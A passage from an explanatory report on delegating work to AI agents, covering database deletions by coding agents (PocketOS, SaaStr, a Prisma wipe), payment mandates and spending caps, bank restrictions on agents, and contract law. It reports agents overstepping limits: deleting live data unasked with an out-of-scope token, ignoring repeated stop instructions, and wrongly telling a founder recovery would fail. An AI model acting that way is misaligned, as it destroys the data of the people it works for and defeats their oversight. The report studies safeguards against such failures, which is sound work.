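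Certified delegation does best in Zhang and Xu's simulations, but they chose the parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute. They also find that platform control becomes more attractive where other people's privacy is at stake, as on a social network. The proposal's main strength is that it gives developers a reason to identify their agents, since identified agents would get access instead of risking a block. The proposal would depend on a certifier that neither platforms nor developers control, and on a standard that is updated as new attacks appear.

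Until such a scheme exists, the distributor should get each supplier's permission before sending an agent to its ordering site, preferably with a token that identifies the agent. It should also instruct the agent to respond to being blocked by stopping and telling the purchasing clerk, and never by trying to pass as a human customer.

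## Letting an agent change software and data

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the live database that held those businesses' records. The agent was Cursor, a popular coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder and the hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, which agree on most of the facts.

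### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The sequence below follows the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database.
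3. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send a deletion command to Railway's API, the channel through which programs control the service. Railway deleted the volume at once, and it was the live one. This took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could still find was three months old.

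On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and its chief executive had told Crane so by Monday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. PocketOS's customers got their records back, but only after a weekend of emergency work.

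### The choice, the access and the platform

The agent's choice was bad whatever access it had, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and the mismatch could have waited for a person. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the choice, because a model produces such an explanation afterwards from the record in front of it. The rule that the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive "git commands" (git is a tool for managing versions of code), which don't include commands to Railway's API. A rule that live data must stay intact would have covered both kinds of command.

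The agent's bad choice became a disaster because its token worked on the live system. With a staging-only token, it could have destroyed only test data. Crane complains that Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do, and that its tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered narrower tokens, for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Both can be right, because most of these narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, not what it can do there, so a token for managing domains on the live system might still have been able to delete the live volume.

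Railway gave customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion made through its website, but no time to cancel one made through its API, as the PocketOS deletion was. This gap could cause losses even without a mistake by an AI agent. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer reported deleting the wrong live volume with the same command, and the post mentions no agent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Railway's staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, so PocketOS had little reason to expect a better answer.

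Crane puts much of the blame on the missing confirmation. But an ordinary confirmation might not have helped, since an agent that has chosen to delete something can also confirm the deletion. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes database tools whose error messages include the option that skips the warning, and agents then use that option. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent by text message. A delay is simpler and works even if the agent confirms the deletion. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours.

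Fixing any one of the three would probably have been enough. PocketOS could only partly influence the model's choice and had no influence over Railway's API, but it could have kept the token out of the agent's reach.

### Other live systems that agents changed

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. SaaStr had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop changing the code. Unknown to SaaStr, the test and live versions of its app shared one database, so every experiment by the agent touched live data.

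The agent then told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). After an accident, the person in charge should get the recovery options from the provider or its documentation, because an agent that has just misjudged a system may misjudge its backups too.

In the July 2026 case, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the structure of a live database with a tool called Prisma. To plan such a change, the version of Prisma in use first wiped a scratch database, called the shadow database, without asking, then replayed all earlier changes in it. The agent entered the live database's address instead of the scratch database's, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov (2026), in *База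 данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, notes that the database belonged to a personal project, and that the agent had direct access to live data with no restricted role and no manual confirmation.

At PocketOS, the agent meant to delete a volume and was wrong about which one. Opus 5 ran a command called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. A person asked to approve it might well have agreed if they didn't also check the address.

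Amazon disputes a report that its coding agent caused an outage in its cloud business in December 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, the Financial Times cited anonymous employees who said the agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage. In a public reply that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that a second outage reported by the newspaper never happened.

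The two accounts of the December outage may be compatible. Amazon didn't address in its reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the newspaper's version doesn't rule out a misconfigured role. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer might not have done it. Both accounts point to access that was too broad, so the disagreement matters little for prevention. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

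Amazon rejected reports that AI-written code had caused outages in its online store. It acknowledged one incident in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Limiting the tool's access would not have prevented that incident, because a person made the change.

### Five protections, applied to PocketOS

| Protection | Likely effect at PocketOS |
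|---|---|
| Separate credentials for test and live systems | The deletion command fails |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS cancels the deletion once someone notices |
| Backups the agent can't reach | The live database still disappears, but PocketOS restores a recent copy |
| Review before a change takes effect | A reviewer rejects the deletion, provided the agent can't bypass the review |
| A tested restoration | PocketOS learns in advance that its newest separate backup is three months old |

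Test and live systems need separate credentials as well as separate data. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked in both staging and production. Replit now gives each app a test database and a live one. Its agent can read a copy of the live data but can't change the live database. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags any of the agent's structural changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy, and asks for approval before applying the changes to the live database. A user who approves carelessly can still lose data. For example, if the user doesn't confirm that a column has been renamed, Replit deletes the old column's contents.

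**Delayed deletion.** A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect the data inside them from database commands. Some time after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, posted *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asking for help after a command inside the database had erased its contents. Railway's delay never applied because the volume was intact, and the accepted reply explained that Railway couldn't undo individual database commands. An agent with full rights inside a database can therefore empty it without triggering the delay.

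**Backups.** A backup is little use if the command that deletes the original also deletes the backup. At DataTalksClub, which runs online courses, Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of students' submissions along with the automated snapshots, according to a post quoted in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*. Railway still warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the data separately. The distributor should keep such exports in an account for which its agent has no credentials.

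**Review.** Many hosting services let people inspect a list of proposed changes before any take effect. Railway had this feature, but the agent went straight to the API. Review works only if the agent's credentials let it propose changes but not apply them. The reviewer also needs to see what a change would destroy. According to Madden, Prisma 8 labels every destructive step in a proposed change, refuses to run a change on a database it wasn't planned for, and no longer has a reset command or a shadow database. Madden works on Prisma and has an interest in presenting these incidents as "tool failures", but removing the shadow database does prevent the mistake Opus 5 made. He concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database's credentials from connecting to it directly.

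**Restoration.** Nobody knows whether a backup works, or how long restoring it takes, until someone has restored it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* (2025) describes a data loss in the ministry's data catalogue, which was then in public testing. Staff identified the problem at 9:00, began restoring a snapshot at 9:50 and had the service back at 11:35. One automated build failed during the recovery, and staff had to propose a change to lift the database's protection against deletion. The protection was sensible, but the recovery plan should have included the step of lifting it. A rehearsal reveals such steps when no customers are waiting.

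### Why code is easier to delegate than live data

Programming teams keep their code under version control, usually with git, which records each saved version. An agent can work on a branch, a separate line of changes that does not change the main version. A reviewer can see which lines differ, and the team can discard the branch or return to an earlier version. Developers usually have copies of the history on their own machines too, so a single deletion seldom destroys it.

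Live data is harder to restore than code because other people keep changing it. In May 2025, an automatic update by a cloud provider corrupted the database of the Center for Open Science (2025), which hosts research projects. No AI agent was involved. The centre restored a backup and had its services running again in about four and a half hours. But the backup dated from the previous evening, so users permanently lost seven and a half hours of work, which would not have happened if the centre had only needed to restore a file of code.

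Code loses part of this advantage once it goes live, because restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one has already done. Teams limit the damage with a staged release, in which a new version first goes to a small share of users or products and spreads only if nothing goes wrong.

A staged release can still miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that a fix Microsoft released in July 2026 had a bug that made servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix was in use worldwide for over three months before it contributed to a major outage in November. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved. But a slow release also leaves known security flaws open for longer. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that IT teams are rushing to repair flaws that AI has uncovered, and that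 some of the repairs have themselves caused outages.

### A change to the reordering software

Suppose the cold store's cod supplier also sells it nine other frozen products, and the usual weekly order for each of the ten is 40 cases at $100 a case. The supplier's new order form uses crates of twelve cases, so the distributor asks its agent to update the reordering software to divide the number of cases by twelve. The agent changes the label from "cases" to "crates" but doesn't add the division. In the first week, the software places orders worth $480,000 instead of $40,000.

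If the software orders a standing quantity each week, it will repeat the mistake every week. If it subtracts the stock on hand, it should stop after one order of each product, since 480 cases last twelve weeks. But if it also records each delivery as 40 cases, its records will show the stock running out after a week, and it will order again.

A cap of twice the usual quantity may miss an order placed in the wrong unit. If the cap ignores units, it accepts the order because the quantity is the usual 40. A cap of twice the usual dollar amount rejects it because the total is $48,000 instead of $4,000.

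The distributor could handle the change like this:

1. The agent edits a branch and runs it with a copy of the stock records and a dummy order form that sends nothing. It has no credentials for the live software.
2. A test that the agent can't edit feeds last year's stock levels to the old and new versions. Only the unit has changed, so each new order should be within one crate, or $1,200, of the old one. The faulty version fails on its first order.
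3. The purchasing clerk reviews a table of old and new orders, and a programmer reviews the code. The table also reveals a decision that the instruction left open. Forty cases make three and a third crates, so the software has to order either 36 cases or 48.
4. The new version orders only cod for the first week, while the clerk orders the other nine products by hand. If the test missed something, the distributor gets one wrong order instead of ten.

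The replay of a full year would probably reveal a fault that appears only with Christmas-sized orders, but the week with cod alone would not.

If code with the wrong unit is still released, a programmer can restore the old version in minutes. But the supplier already has the orders and may not agree to cancel them, and the stock records now mix cases with crates. Restoring the whole database to its state before the release would also erase the records of every genuine sale and delivery since then. It is better to restore the old data to a separate copy, compare it with the live database and correct only the affected entries.

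Railway offers this kind of restoration, which leaves the running database untouched. For MySQL, a common type of database, it can recover the data as it stood at a chosen second, but it keeps the necessary records for only seven days, so somebody should count the fish on the shelves at least once a week and compare the count with the stock records.

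## Letting an agent pay and trade

A distributor can restore a corrupted database from a backup, but once a payment reaches someone else's account, getting the money back takes the recipient's cooperation, the banks' help or a legal right to a refund.

### From instruction to settlement

Suppose the cold store is running low on cod and its agent buys some on a supplier's website. The agent makes five choices before any money moves:

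1. **Product.** It picks 40 cases of frozen fillets over whole fish or haddock.
2. **Seller.** It picks one of three listed suppliers.
3. **Price.** It accepts a total that includes delivery and tax.
4. **Moment.** It commits on Tuesday night, when a day's wait might have brought a discount or a reply from the purchasing clerk.
5. **Account.** It pays by credit card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

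The choice of account largely determines whether the distributor can recover the money. A cardholder usually has weeks or months to dispute a payment. A bank transfer is hard to recall, and most cryptocurrency payments are irreversible.

If the agent pays by card, the supplier's payment company sends the card details and the total through the card network to the distributor's bank. The bank approves the payment after checking that the card is valid, that there is enough credit and that the payment doesn't look like fraud. The money then moves between the banks over the next few days. Bankers call the approval "authorization", although the bank doesn't know whether the principal permitted the purchase. It sees the supplier's name and the $48,000 total, but not the 480 cases of cod or the instruction to keep ten days' stock. Panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks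 could close this gap, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

### What a payment mandate covers

Several companies have designed mandates that accompany a payment. Most rely on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and it stops matching if anyone alters the signed text.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, handles purchases differently depending on whether the user is present. If the user is present, the seller and then the user sign the shopping cart, which lists the items and total. If the user will be away, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand that describes the purchase and sets conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. The agent may then buy anything that fits the description and meets the conditions. In both cases, the card network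 and the bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. The user confirms a purchase in ChatGPT, and the seller receives a token that it can charge only up to a set amount and before a set time. Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with a token tied to one agent, and let the user attach spending limits to it. Visa also has a protocol for agents to sign their requests to a shop, so the shop can distinguish them from other automated visitors. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase supports x402, which lets software pay for a web service when requesting it.

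| Scheme | What someone signs or issues | Who checks it | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | A cart signed by seller and user | The seller and the payment companies | Whether the cart suits the user's purpose |
| AP2, user away | An intent mandate signed in advance | The seller and the payment companies | Whether the mandate matches what the user meant |
| OpenAI and Stripe | A token for one seller, amount and period | The payment processor | Whether the user needed the product |
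| Visa and Mastercard | A card token for one agent, with limits | The network and the bank | The agent's choices within the limits |
| x402 | A signed transfer to one recipient | Software on the blockchain | Whether the seller delivers |

These are the designs as their owners first described them. All are new and still changing, so a deployer should read the current specification before relying on a particular check.

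Valid signatures don't prevent a mistaken order if the mandate lacks the right limits. In the cod example, if the supplier signs a cart of 40 crates for $48,000 and the purchasing clerk signs it too without noticing the unit, every signature is valid, but the distributor has an order it didn't want. An intent mandate for "frozen cod from a listed supplier, at most $5,000, until Sunday" would have stopped the order. But users seldom write such mandates themselves. If the agent drafts the mandate from the user's words, the clerk has to check the draft before signing, just as the facility manager has to check access rules that software has translated from plain language.

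A signature also proves nothing about what happens after payment. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) examined 1,193 successful payments from blockchain addresses associated with x402. Anyone could verify the payer, recipient, amount and time limits from the public record, but not who had approved the purchase, whether the seller had delivered anything, or whether an AI agent had made the payment. The median payment was 10 cents and the largest was $25, so we can learn little from them about larger purchases.

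### Setting the cold store's limits

Suppose the distributor caps each payment at $5,000. The agent could still lose the whole $60,000 budget in a minute by making twelve payments. The agent would also have to split a permitted $8,000 double order of cod into two payments, a habit the distributor wanted to prevent. An $8,000 cap would be better, provided that other limits control the total.

Each row of this table adds a limit to those above it. The clerk reads the list of payments every working evening and can freeze the account.

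| Limit | Most the agent could pay to a stranger before the clerk steps in |
|---|---|
| A budget of $60,000 | $60,000 |
| At most $5,000 per payment | $60,000, in twelve payments |
| At most $10,000 a day | $30,000, from Friday evening to Monday evening |
| A fixed list of payees | Nothing |

Even with the list, the agent can overpay listed suppliers by $30,000 over a weekend. If the distributor can recover 90% of that, as in the earlier estimates, the worst loss falls to $3,000.

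The list of approved payees works only if the bank compares account numbers. A common fraud is an invoice in a real supplier's name with new bank details, and a list of names would let it through. The agent must not be able to add payees either, because a convincing email could lead it to add a fraudster's account. With a fixed list, the agent can't buy from a new supplier when the region runs out of cod, so somebody has to be available to add one.

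The three-way match is an older accounting safeguard against paying for goods that never arrived. The company pays an invoice only if it matches both the order and the delivery note. A program can run this check on the agent's payments, but it would have approved payment for the 480 cases, because the agent ordered them and the supplier delivered them.

The distributor can also give the agent its own account and keep only enough money in it for one day. This limit holds even if someone sets the software's caps wrongly. The broker Robinhood uses a separately funded account for customers' trading agents, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

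### A tip of a quarter of a million dollars

On 22 February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip a stranger on the social network X a small amount of cryptocurrency, but sent everything it held, worth about $250,000. Finder takes that figure from the agent's own post on X, so it may not be exact. An OpenAI employee had built the agent days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", and it had been live for less than three days.

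The post is first-hand, but it can't show why the agent chose the wrong amount, for the same reason that the PocketOS agent's confession couldn't. Two safeguards would have limited the loss: keeping only a few hundred dollars in the wallet, which is enough for an agent that hands out small tips, and setting a transfer cap outside the model. No program could enforce the instruction to make no mistakes, because it didn't specify an amount.

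Automated trading offers an older and much larger example. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the biggest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or some $10 million a minute. There was no AI involved. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the events in an order of October 2013:

1. A technician installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth.
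2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On the eighth server, that function was still there.
3. The old function sent orders to the market without registering that it had already filled them, so it kept on sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. This activated the old function on those too.

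Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, and the account ended up with positions worth several billion dollars.

A cap that appears only in a weekly report would be as useless at the cold store as Knight's was. The bank or payment company has to refuse any payment over the cap. The distributor also needs a way to freeze all the agent's payments at once. The clerk should be able to use it without the agent's help and should have tested it beforehand. The clerk should freeze payments before anyone attempts a repair, since Knight's repair made things worse. An automatic freeze after, say, five payments in an hour would also work at night.

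### Who bears a payment the user didn't want

The law of mistaken payments depends mostly on whether the customer authorized the payment. But a user may have authorized an agent to shop without authorizing a particular purchase it makes. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which draws on a law firm's analysis, notes that because software can't pay damages, responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer, an operator or some other legal person.

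In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers who pay from a bank account by debit card or electronic transfer. If a thief uses a stolen card, the consumer loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days of discovering the theft. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and no limit applies to transfers made after the consumer has gone 60 days without disputing a bank statement.

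Suppose a user gives an agent their bank login and asks for a dozen eggs for at most $10, and the agent pays $31. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it, but this user gets the eggs. The definition also excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access. If a relative or co-worker with access goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission.

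The commentary was written with people in mind, and an AI agent is not a person, but that probably doesn't help the user. If a court regards the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's Comet under a different law, the user made the payment. If the court regards the developer as the one who acted, the user still gave the developer access.

Fraud is harder to classify. If a thief tricks someone out of their password and uses it to transfer money, the transfer is unauthorized. But a person who is tricked into sending the money themselves has generally authorized the transfer, and has much weaker protection. An agent that pays a fraudster after reading a malicious web page resembles both cases but matches neither, because nobody stole the password and the user never saw the lie. Lawyers expect such cases to test the limits of consumer law and end up in court, according to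 Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

Credit cards give US consumers somewhat more. Federal law limits their liability for unauthorized use to $50, but the user of the card must have lacked even apparent authority, meaning that the cardholder hadn't made it look as if they had given permission. Consumers can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or differed from their description, and the card networks' rules let the bank take the money back from the seller. Neither helps when the agent bought exactly what the seller advertised and the user simply didn't want it. (Whether the user could cancel the purchase itself is a question of contract law.)

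In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A record that somebody used the card doesn't by itself prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most €50 or £35 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Giving an agent a password against the bank's terms might count as gross negligence, depending on the facts.

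Two other European rules are especially relevant to agents. The first requires banks, for most online payments, to check the payer's identity in two ways and tie the check to the exact amount and payee. A user can complete this check when approving a finished cart, but not if they are asleep when the agent picks a seller. The second exempts payments to payees the customer has already marked as trusted, so it works like the cold store's list.

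The other rule gives consumers eight weeks to reclaim a payment, even one they authorized, if the seller initiated it, as happens with most card payments. They must show that they had not agreed to an exact amount and that the sum was more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule could cover an agent that spends €900 on an ordinary grocery order, but it would hardly help a user who had signed a mandate for "at most €1,000".

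The UK also requires banks to reimburse most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule was written for cases where a person is deceived, and it is unclear whether it also protects someone whose agent was tricked.

The distributor can rely on much less of this. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts. For a business's bank transfers, US commercial law generally leaves the loss with the customer if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith. An agent with valid credentials will usually pass that procedure's checks. In Europe, a larger company's contract with its bank can waive many of the protections. The $50 limit on credit card liability also applies to most business cards, but again only for unauthorized use. The distributor should therefore ask its bank to put the payee list and the caps into the agreed security procedure, so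 that the bank is also at fault if it makes a payment that breaks them.

### Why banks shut agents out

In October 2026, several large US banks stopped outside agents from acting in customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase announced its block when it presented its third-quarter results, Bank of America described its limits in a television interview on 14 October, and Citi said that outside agents may not log in or make transactions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarizes all three. Morgan Stanley also began blocking agents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the common policy as letting agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Budgeting apps have had that kind of access for years.

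Banks that block agents are also setting terms for those that get through. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November treat a transaction by a customer's agent as approved by the customer, even if the agent misread its instructions or exceeded its limits, unless consumer law provides otherwise. The bank also says it has no duty to check whether the agent stayed within what the customer allowed (The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), relaying Wired). The same month, Citi added a section to its online agreement about customers' responsibility for agents acting on their behalf.

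Such terms can't take away rights under Regulation E, because the underlying statute doesn't let consumers waive them. The terms matter most where the statute is unclear, as it often is with agents. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

The banks give several reasons. JPMorgan fears thousands of "rogue agents" and wants to finish its own protective tools first. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it wants rules on who pays for mistakes. PNC's chief executive says AI developers should be responsible for accidents. Mills quotes unnamed insiders who say some agents appear to act independently of users' instructions, but Morgan Stanley says it has seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The same insiders say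 many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. If that's true, those banks can't reliably tell when an agent has gone rogue either.

Banks also have money at stake. Albu reports that Apollo's chief economist warned that agents could move idle cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined profits. The block both prevents theft and keeps these deposits in place, so we can't tell from it which motive matters more. A bank that worried only about theft could let agents move money between accounts in the customer's own name, but it would lose deposits through those transfers.

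The agent companies argue, essentially as Perplexity did against Amazon, that customers may send an assistant to do what they could do themselves. This argument is weaker against a bank than against a shop, because the bank may have to refund a payment it never had the information to judge. A compromise looks possible. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design an official way for Meta's agents to get access.

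Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026. Finder read their disclosures and found that all five brokers leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage customers replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover bad trades.

### Separating the reasoning from the authority to pay

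Gong and colleagues propose that an agent should never hold the power to pay. It can only submit a structured request that names the payee, amount, asset, payment route and mandate. A separate program with fixed rules checks the request against the mandate, the current policy and any approvals. If the request passes, the program issues a short-lived, single-use token for that exact payment. The system that sends the money checks the token again. The agent may attach its reasons, but they have no effect on the decision.

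The researchers built a prototype and tested it against 36 simulated attacks, nine in each of four areas of finance. They compared it with an agent that could pay directly and with one whose surrounding software checked each request once, before payment.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate payments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| One check beforehand | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
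| Separate authority | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The single check in the middle row caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It missed changes to the payee or payment route made after the check, reused approvals, outdated policies and injected instructions. Software that checks a payment and then hands it back to the agent to execute has the same gap.

No language model took part in the test, and Gong and colleagues say that rates of exactly zero or 100% are to be expected when a design either includes a mechanism or lacks it. The test included only eight legitimate payments, far too few to show how often the rules would block a purchase that the principal wanted. The results confirm that the prototype works as designed, but they don't measure how well a company would write the rules.

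For the cold store, the separate program could be small. It would hold the suppliers' account numbers, the caps per payment and per day, and the maximum number of cases per order for each product. If the agent requested 40 crates of cod for $48,000, the program would refuse because the amount exceeds the $8,000 cap.

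## Letting an agent make contracts

The payment program described above would block a $48,000 payment for 40 crates of cod. But a supplier that sells on 30 days' credit ships the order before anyone pays. The distributor may still owe the money because its agent made a contract, even if no person at the company read it.

### Actual and apparent authority

Companies have always made contracts through people, and the law of agency determines when those contracts bind the company. A distributor's purchasing clerk has actual authority to do what the clerk reasonably believes the distributor wants, based on what the distributor has said or done. The clerk has apparent authority if the distributor's words or conduct lead a supplier to reasonably believe that the clerk may act for the distributor.

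The authority an agent actually has can differ from the authority it appears to have. Say the distributor privately forbids the clerk to order more than $8,000 of fish at a time, but calls the clerk its purchasing manager and has paid every invoice for years. If the clerk orders $12,000 of cod, the distributor probably has to pay, because the supplier couldn't have known about the limit. If the clerk orders a yacht, the distributor owes nothing unless it later approves the purchase, and the seller may have a claim against the clerk.

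An AI agent does a clerk's work but isn't an agent in this legal sense. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the one who acts owes duties such as loyalty to the other. Software can't consent, owe duties or pay damages, so American law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

This can leave the principal worse off. A supplier who deals with a clerk takes the risk that the clerk has neither actual nor apparent authority, while a supplier who deals with software may only have to show that the order came from the distributor's system. A court could apply the apparent authority test by analogy and ask what the supplier reasonably believed, but how far courts will do this for AI agents is unsettled.

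### The rules on automated contracts

In the United States the main rule is section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with a person or with another program, and two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or agreed. According to the official comments, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters expected that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an "electronic agent".

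Under the federal E-SIGN Act, in the U.S. Code (2004), a contract in interstate or foreign commerce can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The provision doesn't define when an action is attributable, so a court has to look elsewhere for the test.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, approved the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national laws. It has no legal force in a country until the legislature enacts it. Under the model law, the parties can agree whose action an automated system's output counts as (UNCITRAL, 2025). If they haven't, it counts as the action of the person who uses the system to produce it, and that person can't disown it merely because it was unexpected.

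An optional article softens this. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The guide applies this article to programming errors and third-party interference as well as to unpredictable AI systems. An order the agent placed because of a malicious email could therefore qualify, but only if the supplier had some reason to suspect it.

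### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on mistakes in trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, which then lost its feed of outside prices and stopped placing new orders.

B2C2, another trader on the exchange, had software that set its prices from other people's orders. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the software would always have a price to use. As orders ran out, the software switched to the fallback. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers as at risk of being unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

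B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake, but four of the five judges disagreed. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority considered what the programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. He had set it mainly to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, so the contracts stood. They added that anything the programmer or operator learned before the trade would also count.

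They also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is different from being wrong about a term of the contract.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He considered the answer obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

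### When no programmer chose the terms

The majority's test works for B2C2's software because a person chose the number 10 and could explain why. If a supplier's AI agent quotes $100 a case after twenty messages with the distributor's agent, nobody chose that price. The model developer's engineers have never heard of the supplier. The supplier's programmer connected the model to a price list, and the sales manager told the agent to get a good margin. None of them considered what a mistaken buyer might accept, so a court that asks what they knew about a mistake will nearly always find that they knew nothing, and the supplier could keep almost any windfall.

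The agent's own record may be more revealing, since it might contain a sentence like "the buyer has probably added a zero, so accept quickly". If a human salesperson thought this, the law would normally treat the supplier as knowing it too. That rule doesn't automatically apply to software, because software isn't a legal agent. Under the majority's test, such a record counts only if a person reads it before the contract forms.

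The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a later court could treat language models differently. Mance's test fits them better because it doesn't depend on who wrote the program. But traders would learn only afterwards which surprising contracts a judge considers reasonable. UNCITRAL considered a general rule on a user's state of mind, including inferring it from how the system was designed and used, but left the matter to judges.

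### What a chatbot's statement can cost

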